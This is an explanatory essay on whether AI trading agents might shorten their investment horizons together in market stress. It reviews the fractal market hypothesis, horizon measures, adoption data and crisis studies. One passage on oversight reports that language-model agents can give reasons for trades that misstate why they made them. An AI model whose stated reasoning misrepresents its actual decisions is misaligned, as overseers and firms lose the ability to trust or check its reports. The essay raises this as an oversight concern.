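# Shrinking investment horizons among automated trading agents in market stress

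## Investment horizons, liquidity and the question at issue

An investment horizon is how long a trader intends to hold a position before judging or closing it. In a large stock market, these horizons run from milliseconds to decades, and traders at both ends buy and sell the same shares at the same prices. According to a long-standing idea in finance, this variety keeps markets liquid, and markets crash when many traders switch to short horizons at once. The idea is newly relevant to AI systems that choose their own trades, because if thousands of them run on the same few models, they might all switch together.

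Suppose a share opens at $100 and falls to $94 by eleven in the morning, with no news about the company. A market maker, a firm that offers to buy and sell all day and profits from the small gap between the two prices, has been buying the whole way down. It meant to hold each share for seconds or minutes. Now it has more stock than it wants, so it lowers its quotes, offers to buy fewer shares at a time, or dumps what it has. A day trader who bought at $98 must sell by the close. She can take the loss now or wait in the hope that the price recovers this afternoon.

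A hedge fund bought the stock at $100 because its analysts expect it to reach $115 within the year. The price has fallen to $94 this morning, but nothing has changed that forecast, so the trade looks better than it did at the open. However, the fund bought with borrowed money, and its lender may want some of it back by tonight. A pension fund that owes its members an income in the 2050s has the least reason to care about the fall. If it keeps a fixed proportion of its assets in stocks, it will even buy more, because the fall has left its stocks below that proportion.

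So the same price leads some investors to sell and others to buy, and the sellers need the buyers. The pension fund can be one of those buyers only if it trades while the others are selling. An investment committee that meets once a quarter is unlikely to act in time, however long its horizon.

### Four meanings of "horizon"

The word "horizon" can refer to at least four quantities, and a single trader can have a different value for each. For example, a fund that buys a stock index and plans to keep it for five years has an investment horizon of five years. Its risk team reviews the position every evening, so its decision interval, the time between reviews, is one day. The team judges the risk from the past twelve months of prices, so its look-back window, the period of past data it uses to form a view, is twelve months. The fund's own rules also require it to sell if the position falls 10%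 below cost. Its effective horizon is how long it can hold the position before a rule like that, a lender's demand or a rush of client withdrawals forces a sale.

The effective horizon depends on how prices move. If the index moves by about 1% on a typical day, with no trend up or down, the fund has roughly an even chance of hitting its loss limit within a year and about a three-in-four chance within five. Managers who sincerely intend to hold for five years can therefore end up holding for only one. If the typical daily move is 3%, the chance of hitting the limit reaches even within two months, so loss limits matter to any account of how stress shortens horizons.

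Horizon compression, the event under debate, is a fall in the investment or effective horizons of many traders at once. A fund that starts to check its positions hourly has shortened only its decision interval; it may still hold them for five years. It is easy to mistake a shorter decision interval for a shorter horizon in AI agents, which can review a position every minute at little expense. Frequent review does give a trader more occasions to sell, so the two may well be connected, but the connection needs to be demonstrated.

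In *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) reports that the length of software task AI models can complete was doubling about every four months by 2024. AI researchers call this length a "time horizon", but it has no bearing on how long anyone holds a share.

### How a sale moves the price

Most stock exchanges match trades through an order book, a running list of the prices at which traders are ready to buy (bids) and sell (offers), with the number of shares at each price. Suppose the best bids for the falling share are 500 shares at $93.90, 1,000 at $93.80 and 2,000 at $93.50. An order to sell 3,500 shares at once uses up all three bids, and the last 2,000 shares sell for $93.50. The 40-cent drop from $93.90 is the order's price impact. If the bids were half that size, the same order would use up all three and leave the seller with 1,750 shares still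 to sell, at whatever price the next buyer would pay.

Liquidity is the ability to trade a large amount quickly without moving the price much. In an order book, it depends on having plenty of bids and offers close to the current price. Market makers post many of these orders in ordinary times, but they can cancel them in a fraction of a second. The bid-offer spread, the gap between the best bid and the best offer, is a rough gauge of how willing they are to post orders. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) reported that spreads on gilts (UK government bonds) were within historical norms despite volatile markets since July.

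Leverage is the use of borrowed money to hold a larger position, and margin is the part of the position that the lender requires the trader to fund. Suppose the hedge fund bought $100 million of the share with $20 million of its own money, and its lender requires a margin of one-fifth. The fall to $94 costs the fund $6 million, leaving it with $14 million of its own money in a position worth $94 million. At one-fifth margin, $14 million supports a position of only $70 million. The lender therefore makes a margin call, which requires the fund, regardless of its $115 forecast, to find cash or sell $24 million of stock, about a quarter of its holding, into a falling market.

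Something like this seems to have happened in the second half of 2026. The Bank of England reports market intelligence that hedge funds contributed to a rise in French government bond yields by selling bonds to reduce their leverage (yields rise when bond prices fall). There was little spillover to other markets. Market intelligence is weaker evidence than a record of who sold what, but the mechanism is the same as in the example and doesn't require AI.

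### Trading algorithms and AI trading agents

Programs have traded for decades, and most are trading algorithms, which follow fixed rules. For example, one might sell a tenth of a position each time the past month's volatility crosses a threshold. An AI trading agent chooses its own trades, using a language model or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) describe the usual academic design for language-model agents as a small firm in software, in which analyst, researcher, manager and trader agents study market data together and then place orders.

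The difference matters most to whoever has to oversee these systems. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that existing rules for algorithms assume that the logic is written down where an inspector can read it, that the system's state is the firm's book of positions, which staff reconcile every day, and that a version that has passed its checks will do the same thing again on the same inputs. Language-model agents violate all three assumptions. The reasons they give for a trade can misstate why they made it, they carry memories between sessions that shape later orders, and they do not reliably repeat a decision on identical inputs. The vendor may also update the underlying model, leaving the firm running a model it never tested.

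An algorithm shortens its holding period according to a rule in its code, which a risk officer can read before the market comes under stress. An agent instructed to invest for the long term may do so for months and then sell everything after one bad headline, and its owner may learn from the trade that its horizon has changed. The effect on the market as a whole is less clear. Agents that respond differently each time to the same situation might spread their sales over hours, which would help, but agents that share a model might still tend to trade in the same direction.

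Here, a fleet is a group of agents that share a model, a rule or a data feed. There is already reason to think that fleets will form. Wang and Saxena observe that builders copy a few published designs, and the most popular of these has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, though stars don't measure how much money is managed with a design.

### How much trading AI agents do now

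Very little, as of late 2026. The best evidence on institutions is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, and published on 26 October. Some 196 firms took part, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included the questions on agents. Figures in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) show that 80% of the 105 had deployed agents of some sort and another 14% planned to within a year. By level of autonomy, and with many firms counted at more than one level, the shares were:

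| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

Two percent of 105 is about two firms. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within the year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments and approving customer outcomes. The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, and a survey of UK firms can miss much of what American hedge funds do. Still, other evidence also suggests limited use. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Breeden also says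 that trading firms mostly keep autonomous AI to lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

A June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, gives very different figures. According to CIO Dive, it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The most likely explanation is that "autonomy" can mean many things. A firm whose agent files documents under fixed rules could report that the agent has autonomy and still belong in the second row of the table above.

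Retail investors have gone further than the banks. On 27 May the American broker Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to AI agents that customers connect themselves. The agents trade from dedicated accounts and, according to The Information, can do so without a human approving each transaction. Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. On 29 September the company said that over 150,000 customers, about 0.5% of its customer base, had such accounts, and it announced agents built into the app. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* reports that Webull, Public.com, eToro and Coinbase offer related services, so the retail total is larger than Robinhood's figure.

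Robinhood said on its October earnings call that customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts, out of nearly $400 billion on the platform, according to 金融界's Chinese transcript, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about 0.06% of the total, and on the order of $1,700 per agentic account. If all these agents sold on the same morning, they would barely affect the market for a large American stock, though they might have a larger effect on the stock of a thinly traded small company.

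Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, notes that users of Robinhood's new in-app agents choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. 金融界's *Robinhood发布可离线自动交易的AI智能体，面向近3000万普通投资者* (2026) lists the options as GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.8. These three models could serve millions of people, which makes the retail accounts a clear candidate for a fleet.

### The argument in five premises

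The worry about AI agents and shrinking horizons is really a chain of claims, and people who find one of them obvious tend to wave the others through. Set out in order, the claims are these:

1. A mix of investment horizons steadies prices.
2. Stress shortens horizons.
3. The shortening helps to cause crashes.
4. AI agents would shorten their horizons together.
5. The result would be worse than with today's traders.

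Premise 1 is the core of the fractal market hypothesis. The example of the falling share, where the pension fund buys what the hedge fund has to sell, fits this premise and another explanation equally well. On the other explanation, supporting the price requires a patient buyer with spare cash, and variety among the other traders doesn't matter.

Premise 2 looks the safest of the five, and the margin call shows one way it can come true. Premise 3 is harder to support. Anyone who sells in a panic has, almost by definition, held for less time than planned, so shortened holding periods will appear in the records of every crash, including those that began because market makers pulled their bids or one large seller was careless. Supporting premise 3 requires evidence that horizons shortened first and that prices fell further as a result.

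Premise 4 describes a shared horizon response, in which many agents shorten their horizons on the same trigger and by a similar amount. This could happen through herding, in which agents copy one another, or through a common rule, in which many separate accounts have the same automatic instruction and the agents have no contact. The Bank of England, in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), is concerned about agents that respond to similar information, which could happen by either route. Robinhood's customers, however, write their own instructions and own different stocks, and it is unclear how much of that variety remains when prices drop.

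Premise 4 could also be true even if the horizon account added nothing to the explanation. If ten thousand agents sell the same share in the same minute, the price will fall whatever anyone believes about horizons, and the simultaneous selling would fully explain the fall. To add anything, the horizon account has to predict something that simultaneous selling alone does not, such as which agents will stay out of the market afterwards and for how long.

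The baseline for the comparison in Premise 5 is today's market, where many traders already run risk overlays (automatic rules that cut exposure when volatility or losses pass a threshold) and leveraged funds already get same-day margin calls. Replacing one of these traders with an agent could leave the market no worse off. The worrying case is an agent that replaces the pension fund and sells at $94, when the committee would have done nothing until its next quarterly meeting.

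Premises 1 to 3 can be checked against price records and several well-documented crashes, since they concern markets that have existed for a long time. The market described in premises 4 and 5 does not exist yet. Robinhood's agentic accounts hold only a quarter of a billion dollars, and the UK survey includes only two or so broadly autonomous firms, so the case for these premises has to rest mostly on simulations, tests of how models behave, and what older trading algorithms did under pressure.

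## The fractal market hypothesis and what price data show

Edgar Peters, an American investment manager, criticised the efficient market hypothesis in *Chaos and Order in the Capital Markets* (1991) and offered an alternative in *Fractal Market Analysis* (1994). According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect the available information, so only news should move them and nobody can get rich by studying old prices. This helps explain why so few fund managers beat the market. It is much less useful for explaining a day when prices fall by a tenth and nobody wants to buy, because it assumes that a seller can find a buyer near the right price. Peters's alternative, the fractal market hypothesis, mainly tries to explain where buyers come from and why they sometimes disappear.

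### Peters's seven propositions

Peters, in *The Fractal Market Hypothesis*, an online overview of the idea, breaks it into seven propositions, the last of which he added after 1994. In paraphrase:

1. A market contains many investors with different investment horizons.
2. Each horizon has its own information. Long-term investors rely more on fundamentals, such as a company's earnings, and short-term traders more on technical information, such as recent price patterns. As long as no single horizon dominates, investors at each horizon provide liquidity to the others.
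3. When long-term investors begin to doubt their information, their horizons shrink, and horizons across the market become more alike.
4. Traders then act on the same information and read it in much the same way, so good news brings heavier buying and bad news heavier selling.
5. With most orders on one side, liquidity dries up and volatility rises.
6. Once the long-term outlook becomes clearer, horizons spread out again and stability returns.
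7. When uncertainty is low, price changes have a stable, finite variance. When it is high, extreme moves are much more common and the variance itself is unstable.

The third proposition attributes shrinking horizons only to doubt. The hedge fund that bought at $100 and got a margin call at $94 had no doubts about its $115 forecast, but its lender still shortened the fund's effective horizon. None of the listed propositions covers that case.

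In the 1994 version of the hypothesis, long-term investors who can no longer rely on the fundamentals either trade on technical factors or stop trading, according to lecture notes from Stony Brook University. Both responses deprive the market of a buyer, but only the first is horizon compression. An investor who stops trading may still keep her shares for decades, even though her bids have gone from the order book.

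A fractal is a shape that looks similar at every magnification. Peters compares a market to a lung, in which each generation of airways is narrower on average than the last but contains a range of widths. If every branch had to be exactly half as wide as its parent, one mistake early in growth would spread through all the later branches, whereas a range of widths makes the lung more robust. Investment horizons correspond to airway widths in this analogy, which illustrates how a range of horizons could make a market more robust but isn't evidence that it does.

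Peters adds two claims to the efficient market hypothesis, that liquidity depends on the mix of investment horizons among traders and that this mix narrows in a crisis. Neither claim requires prices to be predictable. A share's price could move unpredictably for years and the share could still suddenly run out of buyers, so evidence that prices are hard to predict is only weak evidence against the fractal market hypothesis.

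### One fall on two time scales

Peters illustrated the second proposition with a price fall that is disastrous for a day trader but trivial for an investor who trades weekly. To use round numbers, suppose the standard deviation of a share's price changes, a measure of the typical move, is 0.06% over five minutes and 2.4% over a week. The price then drops by 0.36% in five minutes.

For a trader who works in five-minute steps, this is a six-standard-deviation move (0.36 ÷ 0.06). She may never have seen one like it, and if she has borrowed heavily, another could take all her capital, so she sells. For the weekly investor, the same drop is 0.15 standard deviations (0.36 ÷ 2.4), smaller than the move in most ordinary weeks. Her view of the company hasn't changed and the share is slightly cheaper, so she can buy what the day trader is selling.

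Now suppose the weekly investor loses confidence in her view of the company and starts watching the price from minute to minute. The drop is then a six-standard-deviation event for her too, so she sells alongside the day trader. The order book loses a bid and gains an offer, although the drop brought no news about the company. The third, fourth and fifth propositions describe this happening to a large part of the market at once.

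Most of this example doesn't depend on Peters's theory. Any sensible theory of prices implies that a typical weekly move is larger than a typical five-minute move, so a given fall will always look smaller when compared with weekly moves. Peters adds the claim that investors judge a fall against the typical move over their own horizon and trade accordingly. This doesn't describe a pension fund that ignores the market until its quarterly meeting.

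### Self-similarity and the Hurst exponent

Many tests of the hypothesis start by measuring how quickly typical moves grow with time. The usual formula is

σ(τ) = σ(1) × τ^H

where σ(1) is the typical move over one unit of time, σ(τ) is the typical move over τ units, and H is the Hurst exponent, which for prices normally lies between 0 and 1. If each move is independent of the last, H is 0.5, and typical moves grow with the square root of time. An H above 0.5 indicates persistence, in which rises tend to follow rises and falls tend to follow falls. An H below 0.5 indicates that moves tend to reverse, so that a lot of movement at short time scales adds up to less over long ones.

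A full trading week on an American stock exchange has 390 five-minute intervals. If H were 0.5, the typical weekly move would be the square root of 390, or about 19.7, times the typical five-minute move, so a five-minute move of 0.06% would imply a weekly move of about 1.2%. The weekly move assumed in the example was 2.4%, which is 40 times the five-minute move. For 390^H to equal 40, H has to be about 0.62.

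That looks like persistence, but there is a duller explanation. News also arrives overnight and at weekends, when the exchange is closed, and it adds to the weekly move without adding to any of the 390 intervals. The same H can therefore come from trending prices or from the exchange's opening hours. (If H were 0.5, incidentally, the fall of 0.36% would still be only 0.3 of a weekly standard deviation, so the example works for a random walk as well.)

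Prices are self-similar if price changes at one time scale, after rescaling, have the same distribution as changes at another. A chart of five-minute changes would then look much like a chart of weekly changes if the axes were unlabelled. *A distribution-based method to gauge market liquidity through scale invariance* tests for self-similarity by comparing the rescaled distributions at different time scales, and uses this test to study how self-similarity relates to liquidity. A series is multifractal if small and large moves scale differently, so that no single scaling exponent H describes them all.

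Detrended fluctuation analysis is a common way to estimate H. The researcher computes a running total of the returns, cuts it into segments of equal length, fits a trend line to each segment and measures how far the total strays from the line. She then repeats this with longer segments. If segments four times as long have deviations twice as large, H is 0.5, because 4^0.5 = 2. If the deviations are only 1.74 times as large, H is 0.4.

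Peters came to the idea through rescaled range analysis, an older technique of this kind. In *Fractal Structure in the Capital Markets*, he applied it to stock and bond returns from January 1950 to June 1988 and found that they tended to trend in one direction until some outside event changed the direction. Trends in returns don't show who was trading, so researchers testing the hypothesis also need a way to infer the population of investors from a pattern in prices.

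### Models with several horizons

*The Fractal Market Hypothesis and its implications*, a Bank of England paper by Anderson and Noss (2013), uses a quantitative model of investor behaviour and price formation. The agents have different investment horizons and interpret information differently. Anderson and Noss conjecture that the interaction of these agents drives prices and makes them self-similar. The market seems to remain stable as long as the agents interact normally, but prices can crash if that interaction breaks down.

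Mixed horizons may be why real prices look fractal, but this is a conjecture. A model of this type can only show that mixed horizons are enough to generate fractal-looking prices, and a rival line of work suggests that the pattern is easy to produce.

That work began at Olsen and Associates in Zurich. Muller, Dacorogna and colleagues (1993), in *Fractals and Intrinsic Time*, proposed the heterogeneous market hypothesis, which holds that traders operate on different time scales. *Multifractal returns and Hierarchical Portfolio Theory* summarises the group's later finding that, in the currency market, volatility at coarse time scales predicts volatility at fine ones better than the reverse.

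Two imaginary weeks illustrate the distinction. In the first, a currency moves by 1% a day, alternately up and down, and finishes about 1% from where it began. In the second, it falls by 1% every day and finishes about 5% lower. Fine volatility, the size of the daily moves, is the same in both weeks, but coarse volatility, the size of the move over the whole week, is about five times as large in the second. The Zurich finding implies that large daily moves are more likely to follow the second week.

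*A Dynamic Bayesian Model for Interpretable Decompositions of Market Behaviour* (2019) gives the usual explanation that long-term traders affect short-term traders more than the other way round. When prices fall 5% in a week, long-term investors notice, and their orders change the market day traders work in. Daily moves that cancel out by Friday give long-term investors little reason to act.

Corsi (2009), in *A Simple Approximate Long-Memory Model of Realized Volatility*, turned the idea into a forecasting equation, the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model:

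RV(t) = β₀ + β₁ × RV_day(t−1) + β₂ × RV_week(t−1) + β₃ × RV_month(t−1) + ε(t)

RV(t) is realised volatility on day t, calculated from price changes within the day, and ε(t) is the forecast error. The three RV terms on the right are realised volatility on the previous day and its averages over the previous week and month. Corsi associates these three terms with traders who trade daily or more often, investors who rebalance weekly, and investors who act over a month or longer.

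Suppose volatility has been 1% a day for a month, β₀ is 0.1%, and the daily, weekly and monthly coefficients are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.2. A single day at 3% raises the weekly average to 1.4% and the monthly average to about 1.1%, so the forecast for the next day is 1.9%. The shock stays in the weekly average for five trading days and in the monthly average for 22, so its effect fades slowly.

In simulations, the equation reproduces long memory (a correlation between volatility today and volatility long ago), frequent extreme moves, and self-similarity. Yet Corsi points out that it has no true long memory. Three time scales are enough to imitate it, so a fractal-looking price series is weak evidence of a full spectrum of horizons from milliseconds to decades. Such a series may not even require three groups of traders, because the equation is a regression of volatility on its own past and could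 fit just as well if news came in clusters of various lengths.

The heterogeneous market hypothesis is also a more modest claim than Peters's. Both start from traders with different horizons. The Zurich researchers used these differences to explain how volatility passes from one time scale to another, and their account doesn't depend on the mix of horizons stabilizing the market or collapsing in a crisis. The basic HAR model has the same coefficients in calm markets and in panics. A researcher could test Peters's third proposition with it by checking whether β₁ rises relative to β₃ when markets are under stress.

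### Kristoufek's two tests

Ladislav Kristoufek, an economist at Charles University in Prague, tested the hypothesis twice using data from the global financial crisis. The two papers share a main title and both report support for Peters, but they use different methods and, on a close reading, differ on when short horizons dominated.

*Fractal Markets Hypothesis and the Global Financial Crisis* (Kristoufek, 2012) used daily values of the Dow Jones, the NASDAQ and the S&P 500 from 2000 through 2011. Kristoufek estimated the Hurst exponent, H, over a window of 500 trading days, about two years, that moved forward one day at a time. He used detrended fluctuation analysis with segments of 10 to 50 days and treated the size of the fluctuations at each length as a proxy for the activity of investors with that horizon. If short-term investors come to dominate in a crisis, prices should move more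 at short scales relative to long ones, and H should fall before the crisis and stay below 0.5.

Kristoufek also measured activity at the shortest horizons, by extending the fitted line to horizons shorter than the 10-day segments, and calculated several measures of imbalance between horizons. Before any of this analysis, Kristoufek divided each day's return by an estimate of that day's volatility from GARCH, a standard model. Without this filter, Kristoufek explains, a rise in the short-horizon measure could reflect either a change in who was trading or just a rise in variance at every scale.

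H fell from around the turn of 2006 until early 2007, or until the second half of 2007 on the NASDAQ. Over much the same period, the short-horizon measure rose from about 0.04 to more than 0.12. These two results are nearly the same finding, because both numbers come from the same fitted line, and a line that becomes flatter usually starts from a higher point. The ratio between the most and least active horizons also rose, from about 1.2 to 1.6, although Kristoufek considers this the weakest of the results.

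The three indices peaked in the second half of 2007 and then lost 54%, 61% and 57% of their value. The measures eased during those losses. On the NASDAQ, short-horizon activity had returned to its pre-crisis level by about the start of 2009, when prices were near their lowest.

The apparent shift towards short horizons came before the fall in prices, as Peters's causal account requires. But it came during a rally, a year or more before the worst of the panic, and was already reversing when the panic arrived, whereas in Peters's account horizons are shortest when liquidity is worst. Three months of panic make up only an eighth of the two-year window, however, so a brief collapse in horizons in late 2008 could have had little effect on the estimates.

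The second study, *Fractal Markets Hypothesis and the Global Financial Crisis* (Kristoufek, 2013), is better suited to brief episodes. It covers six indices (the NASDAQ, London's FTSE 100, the French CAC 40, the German DAX, Hong Kong's Hang Seng and Japan's Nikkei 225) from January 2000 to May 2013, with about 3,400 daily observations for each.

The method uses wavelets, which are short ripples that fade out at both ends. The researcher slides a wavelet along the series of returns and records, at each date, how strongly the returns rise and fall in step with it. The square of that number is the wavelet power. Stretching the wavelet picks out slower swings, so repeating the process with wavelets of many lengths splits the variance of returns by date and by time scale. The result is a map called the wavelet power spectrum, with dates along one side, time scales along the other, and colours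 for power. Kristoufek outlined the areas where the power was too high to be "red noise", a random series in which each value carries over part of the previous one.

From 2003 to the first half of 2008, hardly any time scale stood out on the six maps. From September to December 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, power rose at many scales, and most at the shortest. It was highest in October and November and had subsided by about May 2009. The three European indices, but not the American and Asian ones, showed a similar pattern in the second half of 2012, which Kristoufek links to the euro debt crisis.

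Peters reproduces the NASDAQ map and regards it as just what the theory predicts. However, daily data can't reveal swings shorter than two days, so this method can't pick out market makers or most day traders among those with "short investment horizons". Kristoufek's returns also leave out overnight price changes, because they run from each day's opening price to its close.

### Frequent news and unchanged horizons

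The larger difficulty is inferring the activity of investors at a given horizon from price variance at that time scale. Kristoufek explicitly assumes that higher volatility reflects more trading activity, and then treats variance at short scales as the activity of short-term investors. But a market can produce much the same variance map even if no investor's horizon has changed.

In a hypothetical market, one piece of news arrives each day and moves the price by about 1%, up or down at random. During a crisis lasting 60 trading days, nine such pieces of news arrive each day. Variances of independent moves add up, so the daily variance is nine times as high and the typical daily move is three times as large (√9 = 3). Every investor keeps the same horizon throughout.

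The wavelet power at a given scale is roughly an average of the variance over a stretch of time about as long as that scale. In the middle of the crisis, compared with normal times, it would be:

| Time scale | Variance relative to normal |
|---|---|
| 5 days | 9.0 |
| 20 days | 9.0 |
| 60 days | 9.0 |
| 125 days | 4.8 |
| 250 days | 2.9 |
| 500 days | 2.0 |

At scales of up to 60 days, the average covers only the crisis and stays at 9. At 250 days, it mixes 60 days of crisis with 190 ordinary ones and falls to (60 × 9 + 190 × 1) ÷ 250 = 2.9, so the short scales appear much brighter than the long ones. The brightest spots are likely to be at the very shortest scales, because a ripple of a few days gives a dozen or more separate readings in 60 days, compared with about one for a 60-day ripple, and the highest of many readings tends to be higher than a single one. The red-noise benchmark doesn't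 correct for this, since it assumes constant volatility and any large burst will stand out against it.

The map could therefore have looked much the same whether or not horizons changed in 2008, so it is weak evidence either way. The 2012 study used a volatility filter to avoid this problem, but the 2013 paper describes no such filter. With the filter, the shift towards short scales appeared in 2006 and 2007, well before the autumn of 2008.

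One defence is that trading volume and price changes are correlated, and Kristoufek cites older studies of the link. But higher volume can also come from investors with long horizons. A pension fund that sells a share in October 2008 after holding it for twenty years adds to that day's volatility just as a day trader does.

The Zurich asymmetry supports a better reply. In the imaginary market, the direction of each move is random, so a turbulent week is no more likely to follow a week of daily falls that add up to 5% than a week in which moves of the same size cancel out. Coarse volatility, measured by squared moves, would therefore predict fine volatility exactly as well as fine predicts coarse, however the news was bunched. In real currency markets the two predictions are not equally good, so something in those markets must respond to the accumulated move over a longer period. Traders who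 work on different time scales are the obvious candidate. *Heterogeneous volatility cascade in financial markets* also gives some direct evidence for them, citing questionnaires in which currency dealers reported a range of time horizons.

The reply counts against the pure news story, but it isn't enough to support Peters's claim. A trader with a look-back window of a week may respond to that week's fall but intend to hold her next position for only ten minutes. Margin calls could also produce the asymmetry, since a fund will run out of cash when a week's losses add up but not when gains cancel them. The asymmetry is also a general feature of the currency market, so it isn't evidence that horizons shrink in a crisis.

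### Tests on later crises

Peters also draws support from later studies that applied Kristoufek's wavelet technique to other markets, including emerging markets and bitcoin. Any that used unfiltered returns have the same weakness as the original study. Tests of H are more informative because an increase in the size of all moves doesn't by itself change H.

The broadest recent study goes against Kristoufek's prediction. In *The Network Adaptive Market Hypothesis*, Bhandari, Sahu and Parida (2026) estimated H for 17 national stock indices and five commodities between January 2001 and July 2026, using overlapping windows of about two years. They compared windows that covered the 2008 crisis, the euro debt crisis, COVID-19 or the war in Ukraine with all the others. H was higher in the crisis windows for 16 of the 17 stock indices, for example by 0.105 in Germany, 0.092 in the United States and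 0.079 in Japan. The exception was China, where H was 0.036 lower.

The American figures imply an average H of about 0.43 outside crises and 0.52 during them. Under Kristoufek's interpretation of H, short-term investors dominated in the calm years and lost that dominance in the crises. The lowest American value, 0.239, came from a window between December 2013 and October 2015, outside all four crises.

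These estimates are noisy. They use only the dates on which all the markets traded, about half of all trading days, and each window mixes panic with recovery. Over the full sample, none of the 22 markets had an H distinguishable from 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with the persistence Peters found in data for 1950 to 1988. Still, independent noise would be unlikely to push 16 of 17 indices the same way, though the noise may be shared, since stock markets move together.

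Bhandari and colleagues attribute the rise to trending prices as investors flee to safety. Their explanation shows that the hypothesis can support opposite predictions. Kristoufek expects H to fall in a crisis because short-term activity adds movement at short scales. But if most orders are on one side of the market, as Peters's fifth proposition says, prices should trend and H should rise. A supporter could claim either result as a success, so a test of H is weak evidence unless the researcher predicts a direction in advance. In 2012, Kristoufek predicted a fall, so the newer result counts against that version of the hypothesis.

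Studies of the COVID-19 crash also disagree. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the financial market efficiency* (2025) collects several of them. One found that multifractality increased in the American, Japanese and eurozone stock markets but decreased in the Chinese market. Of two studies of cryptocurrencies, one concluded that the pandemic had made them more efficient and the other less. *The short-term effect of COVID-19 pandemic on China's crude oil futures market* (2022) reports that Chinese oil futures failed almost all the tests for a random walk before the pandemic and passed most of them during it, with H close to 0.5. These exceptions count against a general law about crises, though none of the studies measured investors' horizons directly.

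Oh (2025), in *Nonlinear Evidence of Investor Heterogeneity*, argues that price and volume data are poorly suited to the question because they mix the actions of different investors. Oh instead used the amounts that retail, institutional and foreign investors bought and sold each day on the Korean stock market from 2015 to 2024. The exponents for buying were 1.36 for retail investors, 1.12 for institutions and 1.04 for foreigners. Values above 1 are possible for a series of trading amounts and indicate strong persistence. When Oh shuffled the days, most of the exponents fell to around 0.5, so the persistence came from the timing of the trades. The three groups behave differently, as the first proposition requires.

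At the start of the pandemic, the exponents for buying and selling rose sharply in all three groups. Oh considers this consistent with longer execution horizons, meaning that investors split their orders and took longer to complete them. Longer execution horizons are compatible with the shorter investment horizons that Peters predicts. A fund that takes three weeks to sell shares it had meant to keep for ten years has a long execution horizon, but it has also cut its investment horizon.

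Net purchases are more relevant to the fourth proposition, which implies that investors become more alike in a crisis. During the pandemic the groups diverged. Persistence in net purchases jumped among foreign investors, who mostly bought or mostly sold for long stretches. It stayed low or fell among retail investors, whose buying and selling largely offset each other. Some divergence is unavoidable because every sale needs a buyer, so all investors' net purchases must add up to zero. The Korean records show who was buying and who was selling, which no price series can do. They don't include how long investors had meant to hold, and researchers need records of actual holdings for that.

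## Whether stability comes from variety or from patience

According to the fractal market hypothesis, a market is stable because its investors have many different horizons. The rival explanation is that enough of them are patient, and will buy when the price falls and wait for it to recover. A market in which everybody is patient should be fragile if stability comes from variety, but very steady if it comes from patience.

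### Three markets

Imagine a market with 100 investors. For every 1% that the price falls below what the shares are worth, each patient investor buys $1 million of shares and each short-horizon investor sells $0.5 million. An outsider now has to sell some shares. The price falls until the patient investors are buying enough to absorb both the outsider's sale and the short-horizon investors' sales:

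fall in % = Q ÷ (P − 0.5 × S)

where Q is the outsider's sale in millions of dollars, P is the number of patient investors and S is the number of short-horizon investors.

Suppose one market has 100 patient investors. A second has 50 patient and 50 short-horizon investors, and this mix never changes. A third starts with the same mix, but its patient investors all switch to a short horizon once the price is down 10%.

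| Market | Fall after a $200 million sale | Fall after a $300 million sale |
|---|---|---|
| All patient | 2% | 3% |
| Half patient, always | 8% | 12% |
| Half patient until the price is down 10% | 8% | No floor |

In the market with the 10% rule, the outsider has sold $250 million by the time the price is down 10%. All 100 investors then become sellers, and nobody is left to buy the remaining $50 million at any price. Until then, the two mixed markets behave identically, so a regulator who surveyed investors about their horizons or measured price impact after an ordinary sale would get the same results in both. The fund with a five-year horizon and a 10% loss limit is an example of an investor in the market with the rule.

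Variety alone doesn't determine whether a market is stable. A market with 70 patient and 30 short-horizon investors is as varied as one with 30 patient and 70 short-horizon investors. With 70 patient investors, a $200 million sale lowers the price by 3.6%. With only 30, each 1% fall prompts $30 million of purchases and $35 million of sales, so the price keeps falling after even a tiny sale.

Variety does make the market safer, however, when patient investors have different breaking points. Suppose that one gives up when the price is down 10%, another at 12%, another at 14%, and so on. The $300 million sale then lowers the price by 13.6%, and the fall stops there after only two of them have given up. A survey of investors' horizons would not reveal these differences.

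This arithmetic overstates how stable an all-patient market would be, because it assumes that patient investors watch the price and have spare cash. If they all met only once a quarter, somebody else would have to hold the outsider's shares until the next meeting. Market makers and day traders can do this for minutes or hours, which is a good reason to have some short-horizon traders. They let a seller trade immediately, but they can't hold the shares from a large sale for long.

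### LeBaron's market of long and short memories

Blake LeBaron, an economist at Brandeis University, has built artificial stock markets to study what happens when traders with different time horizons compete. *Evolution and Time Horizons in an Agent-Based Stock Market* (LeBaron, 1999) describes an early one, with a single stock that pays a random dividend. In the version published in 2001, a population of long-horizon agents reproduced the textbook result, in which prices reflect the dividends, but a mixed population did not easily evolve into a long-horizon one.

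In this work, "horizon" means the look-back window. *Asset Pricing Model with Heterogeneous Investment*, which studies investment horizons, warns that the two concepts are "completely different and unrelated".

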